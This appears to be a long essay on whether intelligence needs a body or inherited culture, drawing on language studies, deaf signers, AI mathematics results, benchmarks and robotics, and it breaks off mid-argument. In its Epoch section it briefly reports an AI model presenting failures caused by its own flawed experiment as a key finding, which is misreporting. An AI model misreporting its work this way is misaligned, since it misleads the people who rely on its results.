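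Eighteen laboratories later tried to reproduce the action-sentence compatibility effect with 1,278 people, and none of them found it. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, decided in advance to treat any effect below 2.5% as negligible. The native English speakers took an average of 1,935 milliseconds to start moving, whether or not the direction of their movement matched the one in the sentence. Glenberg and Kaschak were among the researchers, so it is hard to blame the failure on hostile or inexperienced experimenters.

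Some supporters of embodiment think the average hides an effect. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* points out that results in almost every laboratory had two peaks, one for people who were faster when the directions matched and one for people who were slower. It suggests that the complicated procedure may have produced both peaks. This is possible, but the theory had predicted that people would be faster. Its supporters would now need to predict who will be slower and test that prediction on new people.

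Morey and colleagues think their result weakens only one line of evidence. Brain scans still show activity in areas that control movement when people read action words, but the scans do not show that this activity is necessary for understanding. The brain area that controls the leg might become active because the reader has already understood the word "kick", just as someone's mouth waters after they read a menu.

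### Deaf children and the creation of a language

Most deaf children can see and move normally, but many grow up without a language they can fully perceive. Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* In an American survey cited in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, only 5.8% of hearing parents said they used American Sign Language.

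Deaf children who learn to sign from birth reach the same stages of language and thought at the same ages as hearing children, so deafness itself does not delay either. Deaf children who are first exposed to a sign language after the age of five to seven often have lasting trouble with grammar, and they do worse at reasoning by analogy. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* concludes that too little language early in life has irreversible effects.

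Some deaf people, called homesigners, are never exposed to a sign language and invent gestures to communicate with their families. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* tested whether adult homesigners understood that other people can be wrong. In a typical test, someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. Most five-year-olds know that the first person will look where they left it. The adult homesigners had watched people all their lives but had not acquired this understanding. Such tests are hard to explain to someone who shares no language with the tester, so the results may underestimate what the homesigners understood.

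If these results are right, people need language for some abilities that look like basic intelligence. But homesigners show what one person can do without inheriting a language. According to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*, homesigners have separate gestures for the way something moves and the path it takes. One wiggled his fingers in one spot to show the flutter of falling snow. Unlike children who learn an established sign language, homesigners seldom combine such gestures into longer sequences. *Limits to Learning* describes a hypothetical feral child who could not invent language even with an IQ of 200. That child would have less to work with than a homesigner, who has a family to communicate with.

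Homesigners in Nicaragua created a full language once they were in regular contact with each other. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. A school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1983 it and a vocational school had more than 400, according to *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages*. The teachers tried to teach the children to lip-read Spanish. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes how the children instead developed a shared set of signs on the school bus and in the playground.

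Younger children who joined later made the language more systematic. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek reported in 2004 that the first group of signers often described something rolling downhill with a single sign that combined the rolling and the descent, as a hearing person's gesture would. Later groups more often used a sign for "roll" followed by a sign for "down", and could reuse each sign in other sentences. The older signers did worse than the younger ones on tests of whether they understood that other people can hold false beliefs, but they improved over the next two years as they learned more signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

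Nicaraguan Sign Language is evidence for both sides. No individual produced it, and the children needed a community, as the collective-brain account predicts. But most of the change took place within a few decades, without hundreds of generations of accumulated trial and error. Children evidently have a strong ability to find and impose patterns, and can turn inconsistent gestures into a grammar that nobody taught them. The Nicaraguan children did not start from nothing, though, since they had seen hearing people's gestures, and their families and teachers had a language of their own. Cena, a new sign language in a Brazilian village, shows that such languages can also develop without a large school.

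### Language models as learners without a body

Everyone in these studies had a body and some contact with other people. The children who never walked could see, hear and reach for things, blind people could touch and move, and homesigners lived with their families. Nobody has studied a person who lacked all of this, and no ethical experiment could. Language models trained only on text come closer to lacking all of it, although people with bodies wrote the text.

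Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with existing ratings by thousands of people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how exciting or pleasant a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five covered actions with different parts of the body. The table shows the number of scales on which a model's ratings matched an individual person's about as closely as another person's did.

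| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, gives some of the correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. For how good or bad a word is, the correlations were above 0.90 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For actions with the feet and legs, they were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. On the visual scale, they were 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, which had learned from pictures as well as text.

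Xu and colleagues suggest that the pictures helped, because GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. But the two models also differed in many other ways, and Gemini, which had also learned from pictures, did not reach the human standard on any sensory scale. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models trained on pictures did no better at recognising sensory contrasts than similar models trained only on text. BERT, a small text-only model from 2018, was the most accurate of all, at 72%.

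The models that Xu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer work suggests that part of the problem is getting models to use information they already have. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini additional training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. This raised the correlation between the model and people on which words are alike in sensation and movement from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, and it improved the model's results for movement even though those ratings covered only the senses.

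A few thousand ratings cannot contain everything people know about how things feel. The improvement carried over to another language and from the senses to movement, so the model had probably already learned much of the relevant information in its original training. But training it on questions and answers about the same subject hardly improved its ratings.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar difference between knowing something and using it. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into types such as sensations, feelings, social situations and associated words. Models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. The best model's pattern of answers correlated at 0.38 with people's, compared with about 0.97 between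 two groups of people. Larger models did no better. But when the researchers asked directly how strongly a word was connected with a sensation or a feeling, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human standard, and larger models did better.

These tests measure whether a model describes concepts as people do, not how well it reasons. A person born blind also has unusual associations for "cow" and may still be an excellent vet or mathematician. The low motor scores may matter more for practical skills. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe the details of movement, so text would contain little of this tacit knowledge. A system that proves theorems can probably do without it, but a robot has to get it from another source, such as its own practice.

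## Discoveries made by AI systems

Making a discovery is a harder test for a machine without a body than rating words, because the machine cannot copy an answer that does not exist yet. What a discovery shows about the wider claim depends on what the system inherited from people, how many possibilities it tried, how the answer was checked, and what people did during the work.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

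People have played the board game Go for more than 2,500 years. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning partly from human games. In 2017 the company presented its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings, so its play was random at first.

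For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. AlphaGo Zero improved these estimates by self-play, in a loop of four steps:

1. Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 short simulations. The network's estimates steer them towards promising moves.
2. The program chooses a move that did well in the simulations, and plays both sides this way until the rules decide a winner.
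3. It adjusts the network so that its estimates of moves come closer to the results of looking ahead, and its forecasts come closer to the actual winner.
4. The improved network steers the simulations in the next games.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, which gives the network a slightly stronger player to learn from. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. During training, it rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later favored some that professionals did not know.

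The program needed a great deal of trial and error. Assuming about 200 moves a game, it examined some 1.6 trillion positions. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the program had seen almost none of them and must have learned patterns that also held in new ones.

Surveys suggest that over 20 million people play Go, so humanity has played more games than AlphaGo Zero did. One reason human players reached a lower level may be that skill is lost when people copy one another, as Henrich's model describes. AlphaGo Zero avoided this loss because every game improved the same network. However, the program also examined about 320,000 positions per game, far more than any person could, so the comparison does not show that it learned more from each position.

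The rules of Go amount to a perfect simulator, because a computer can use them to work out exactly which position follows any move and who has won, with almost no computation. If the simulator were slightly wrong, the program would learn moves that win in the simulator and lose in real games. Self-play can replace a tradition of expert play when such a simulator exists, but most of medicine and engineering has none. People also gave AlphaGo Zero the game itself, the design of the network and the method of looking ahead.

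### AlphaEvolve and program search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, uses evolutionary program search, in which a language model proposes variants of a program and an automatic test selects among them. One of its tasks was to find a faster way to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. For tables of four rows and four columns, the school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The search went as follows:

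1. People wrote a starting program that looks for multiplication methods, and a test that gives a program a better score if it finds a method with fewer multiplications.
2. AlphaEvolve took some earlier programs and their scores from a database and put them into a prompt.
3. A language model suggested changes to the code.
4. A computer ran the changed program and scored it.
5. AlphaEvolve saved the promising programs, including some that differed from the leaders so that the search would not get stuck, and returned to the second step.

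The result was a method for multiplying matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. It was the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years among methods that also work on larger matrices by dividing them into blocks. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

The process resembles Campbell's blind variation and selective retention, except that the variation is far from blind. A random change to a program would nearly always stop the program from running. The language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so many of its suggestions run and some improve the program. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of suggestions per problem, while FunSearch, an earlier system with a weaker language model, needed millions. Better suggestions should reduce the search needed, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

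Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and two colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. The 36 ties are hard to interpret because the language model may have been trained on the known solutions. The 23 improvements were new, but Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of them in a few months. The system also seemed to do better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this". The team does not know why, so part of their method was causally opaque, like the last steps of preparing cassava.

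AlphaEvolve works only on problems where people can score partial success. Many mathematical questions have no such score, because a proof is either complete or not. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a later system from several of AlphaEvolve's developers, in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean, a computer language for mathematics, checks that each step follows logically from what came before. The system solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Checking each step gives the search some feedback, but this is weaker than a score for partial success, since a step can be correct and still bring the proof no closer to completion.

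### Mathematics in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were settling questions that specialists had failed to settle for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of n places. Researchers had assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as n² for the first and n³ for the second. The paper lowers these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, that would save only about 1% of the steps, but many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the two assumptions.

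An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The model needed an argument that covers lists of every length, which testing examples could not have provided. The questions and most of the available tools came from earlier human research.

The next day OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups, after giving its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the groups as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it received. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and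 repaired 14 others.

Histories of human discovery rarely include the failures, so the figure of 4,000 is valuable. OpenAI told the press that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of computing on the company's ChatGPT Pro service. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours per published result. In one sense, OpenAI relied on trial and error, since it tried many problems and published its successes.

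The model could not have found each proof by blind search. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a result took between one and 20 million tokens. If one attempt at a short proof takes 4,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow 5,000 attempts. There are vastly more possible texts of that length, so the model must have concentrated its attempts on promising approaches.

Part of that guidance came from the human mathematics in the model's training data. Another part probably came from training in which the model attempted many problems and the developers reinforced whatever led to correct answers. That trial and error took place before the model received the open problem, so the three hours do not include it, just as a count of the words a child hears does not include the evolution of the child's brain.

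A model given a single prompt can also try and abandon many approaches before it answers. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with even a summary of the model's attempts. For the others, OpenAI has not disclosed how many approaches failed first.

### The Hirsch conjecture and linear programming

Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains two results that OpenAI published on 24 November. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as how many tables and chairs a factory should make from a given amount of wood and labour. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, a common procedure, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it cannot improve the plan.

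In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the shortest walk along the edges between any two corners of a flat-sided shape never takes more steps than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. On a cube, with six sides and three dimensions, three steps are always enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that breaks this limit by about 5%. His result left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says only that the length of the walk grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. OpenAI's proof, which has a Lean certificate, shows that the length can grow faster than any such power.

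In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a project in 2010 in which mathematicians worked on the conjecture together online but could neither prove nor disprove it. On the collective-brain account, a connected group of specialists should do well, so their failure suggests that the problem was hard. But the model had an advantage over them because it could draw on 16 more years of published work.

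According to Huiberts, the smallest shape in the new construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Writing that number down would take ten billion billion digits, so nobody could have found the shape by testing shapes one at a time. Any search that took place was among ideas for a proof. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or how much people steered it, so the extent of the search is unknown.

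The second result is an efficient method for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 ellipsoid method was also efficient, but it needed more steps for longer numbers. Huiberts calls the problems behind these two results the two big open problems in optimisation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would imply that the number of primes up to any point stays close to a known estimate.

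In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. It failed, but showed that at least 67.2% of them do. Mathematicians had previously proved this for only 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the model drew on decades of earlier research.

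The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. The argument derives from one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem.

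*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude. A number theorist quoted there says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Claude's failure in August is only weak evidence for this, since the model and the available mathematics may both have improved by November.

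Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The proof was made with another company's AI and used the result from OpenAI's AI, and a person made the connection between them. An AI system had thus contributed something that others built on, which counts against Bakshi's objection that AI systems inherit the products of culture without taking part in the process.

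The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean announced the next day that it had passed their checks. Other mathematicians ran it too, and several different checking programs guarded against errors in any one of them. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the proof, but they do not yet know why it works. Experts cannot make sense of Alpöge's short description of the argument, according to Quanta Magazine, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. They may come to understand it, since experts have already worked through OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

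How much Claude searched before finding the proof is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the proof. Many agents working in parallel may have tried and discarded a huge number of approaches, or a few long conversations may have been enough.

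A result that builds on earlier work can still be a discovery. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Similarly, Einstein gets credit for general relativity even though he used Riemann's geometry.

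### A search through DNA databases

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. This was a large parallel search, in which the agents worked for a total of about 20,000 hours, roughly what one person works in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

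*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports a dispute over how independent the search was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

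If both sides are right about the facts, this was a multiple discovery, and anyone who searched the same data in a suitable way could have found the system. It would then matter a great deal who chose what to look for. A person who tells 950 agents which genes to examine, and what an interesting result would look like, has already ruled out most of the possibilities. If the agents made those choices themselves, more of the discovery was theirs. It is unclear from the public accounts who made them.

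### Bodies, inherited knowledge and search

None of these systems had a body, so a discoverer does not need one to find a proof, a faster algorithm or an unknown set of genes in a database. This refutes the strongest form of the embodiment thesis for these kinds of discovery, but it does not show that the knowledge behind them could have arisen without bodies. For example, people collected the samples for the DNA databases and extracted and sequenced the DNA in laboratories.

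Inherited knowledge was much harder to do without. AlphaGo Zero needed no record of human play, but every later system relied on language models trained on human writing. Their proofs were new, and specialists who knew the same literature had failed to find them, which counts against the idea that a machine can only repeat the culture it absorbs. The results do not show what an AI could discover in mathematics if it had to start with counting.

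The amount of search varied widely, and knowledge seems to have partly replaced search. AlphaGo Zero, which started with almost no knowledge of how to play well, examined over a trillion positions. OpenAI's model started with much of human mathematics and usually needed a few hours per result. The 30-dial lock showed the same trade-off. An AI with more inherited knowledge or better reasoning needs less luck, and the same is presumably true of people.

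Nearly all of these successes come from fields where a computer can check an answer quickly and reliably. Epoch AI tested models in November 2026 on research tasks that need human judgement to grade, and the models did not meet the standard it expects of its employees.

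## AI systems on unfamiliar tasks, research work and physical tasks

Researchers have tested AI systems on unfamiliar tasks, physical tasks, and research work that only a person can judge. Systems that only absorb what people have accumulated should do badly at tasks nobody has written about. They should struggle most where people rely on physical skill if thought depends on a body.

### Games without instructions

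According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Yann LeCun argues that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of computer games released in March 2026, comes fairly close to testing this. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep private for their own tests and for competitions.

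The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and an AI takes a actions, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100, which earns it 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%.

At launch, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. The score depended on the number of actions as well as the levels completed, so a model that finished every level with ten times as many actions as a person would have scored only 1%.

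Scores then rose very quickly. The figures in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | under 1% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | score tripled |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
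| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players do not forget their reasoning after every move.

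In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. To set this baseline, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, counted only those who completed it. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even on games that both could solve. As late as the summer, it described the games as easy for humans and hard for AI.

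*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the model's efficiency score counts only actions in the game, however much the model reasons between them. A model may therefore consider and reject many plans before it makes a move. This is mental trial and error, which Simonton's theory also attributes to human inventors. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

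*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games, although some versions had extra training on recordings of the system's earlier work. The system was built on a freely available model and ran on a single graphics card without internet access.

The models that closed the gap between people and machines had neither a body nor a childhood among people, so the gap must have had another cause. In March, a sceptic could have taken it as evidence that AI needs one or the other. A sceptic can still argue that the models learned about objects and space from material made by people with bodies, but that only concerns where their knowledge came from and is no longer a reason to expect them to fail.

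The games are also much simpler than the real world. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize does not consider the result to be proof of artificial general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the next version of the test, due in early 2027, will require models to invent new ideas.

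### Long tasks and research work

The research organisation METR measures what AI models can do by how long the same work takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long people with relevant expertise usually need (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a set of new, harder tasks, and estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

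A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model works for 27 hours or could replace an employee for three days. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check. Long tasks are expensive to create and time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) used in January took people eight hours or more, which made estimates for the strongest models uncertain.

Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but that improvement is harder to measure.

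The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

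The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

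Epoch published another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did, however, match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

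Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, the models will always fail most of what remains. The best average score, which rose by 17 points between the two rounds, is probably a better guide to progress.

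The weaknesses Hong describes count against a simple version of the claim about trial and error. The models had been trained on far more of the written record than any employee had read, and could have produced dozens of drafts. They did not use that advantage, because more attempts help only if someone can tell which one is better. AlphaEvolve had an automatic test for this, and the Lean proof checker served a similar purpose in mathematics, but the models at Epoch had to evaluate their own drafts.

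Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes a similar experience in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He had the model build a website about a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not detected either one on its own. This is one user's experience, and Mollick admits that vague instructions may have been partly to blame.

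The people in Epoch's comparison are also its own employees, who have seen which charts their colleagues reject and which questions its readers ask. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and a clever outsider might fail some of the same tasks in their first week. Freelance work depends less on knowing one organisation, since clients usually have to explain what they want. The best AI agent at first produced acceptable work for 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 raised this to 15.8%. It still failed on most of the projects, so a lack of inside knowledge cannot fully explain why AI systems fail at such work.

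### Moravec's paradox and robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this paradox to evolution, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent.

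Some of Moravec's examples are now out of date. Computers recognise objects well, and robots can walk on rough ground. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot trained to walk in a simulator had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. Driverless cars have become common in several cities. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 120 million miles without a human driver, and the company estimated that they had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

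Handling objects in an unfamiliar place has proved harder. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested robots in homes that were not in their training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, but they did not always succeed. Their model had learned from recordings from about 100 other homes, data from other kinds of robots, and pictures and text from the web. With training data from that many homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

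The company chose the tasks for these tests. The tests took place before the large gains that AI models made in 2026, so the results are a minimum for what robots can do now. Still, they fall far short of what an ordinary person can do in a stranger's kitchen, such as cooking a meal and then repairing the tap. Moravec's paradox probably still holds for handling objects, but much less for vision and walking.

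A lack of data and good simulators may explain more than evolution does about why robots struggle with manual tasks. The internet contains trillions of words but very few recordings of what fingers do and feel. Simulators also model wet dishes and crumpled cloth less accurately than legs moving on solid ground. Without a good simulator, a robot has to practise in real time and may break things.

If the obstacle is a lack of data and quick feedback, AI should also struggle with mental work that lacks them. Its difficulty with Epoch's tasks, which take place entirely on a computer, suggests that it does. Robots that fail at physical tasks such as handling plates already have bodies, so their failures are not evidence that a mind needs one.

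### Learning on the job

Someone who works in a restaurant kitchen for a month becomes a better cook without writing anything down. Language models generally do not learn this way. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they usually stay the same while people use it. Whatever the model learns during a job has to go into the text it is processing or into files it can read later.

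AI systems can achieve a good deal with such notes. Frieder's system recorded the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out, and small programs it could reuse. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the games, and when ARC Prize let it run code, it built its own tools. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat, then modelled how the guards moved. It checked its predictions against what happened. Each tool built on the last, so a single system accumulated techniques within one game.

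But a model's notes may leave out things it later needs. This evidently happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 30 points lower when it had to rely on notes than when it kept all its reasoning. Tacit knowledge is even harder to keep in notes because, by definition, nobody can fully write it down. A machine can acquire it only through practice that changes its weights.

Robots have begun to learn in this way. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a model trained on its robots' own attempts and on corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, this training made the robots more than twice as fast at finishing jobs and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. However, the robots learned in rounds of training that the company organised, whereas a cook learns while working.

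According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, said in spring 2026 that AI still lacked the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. The claim about breakthroughs was out of date by November, when the Riemann hypothesis had a proof. The claim about learning is now only partly right. Within a task, the best models learn an unfamiliar game from fewer actions than most people need, although their original training takes vastly more words than a child hears. But they lack a reliable way to carry everything they learn in one job over to the next.

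Bloom and colleagues found that skilled contractors who did not know METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as the people who maintained it. This suggests how much familiarity with the software could matter. A model that begins every job without memory of the last one has the same disadvantage each time, unless someone has written down what the maintainers know.

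## What the human record implies for AI

The evidence about people says something about machines only if several further claims are true. One version of the inference runs as follows:

1. Most human achievement rests on knowledge that populations built up by trial and error and that individuals mostly absorb.
2. An AI cannot absorb all of that knowledge from records, because some of it is tacit or comes only from taking part in a culture.
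3. An AI cannot build up equivalent knowledge for itself, because it would have to learn from the real world, which is slow.
4. Machines have no other advantage that makes up for this.
5. Therefore AI cannot match humans.

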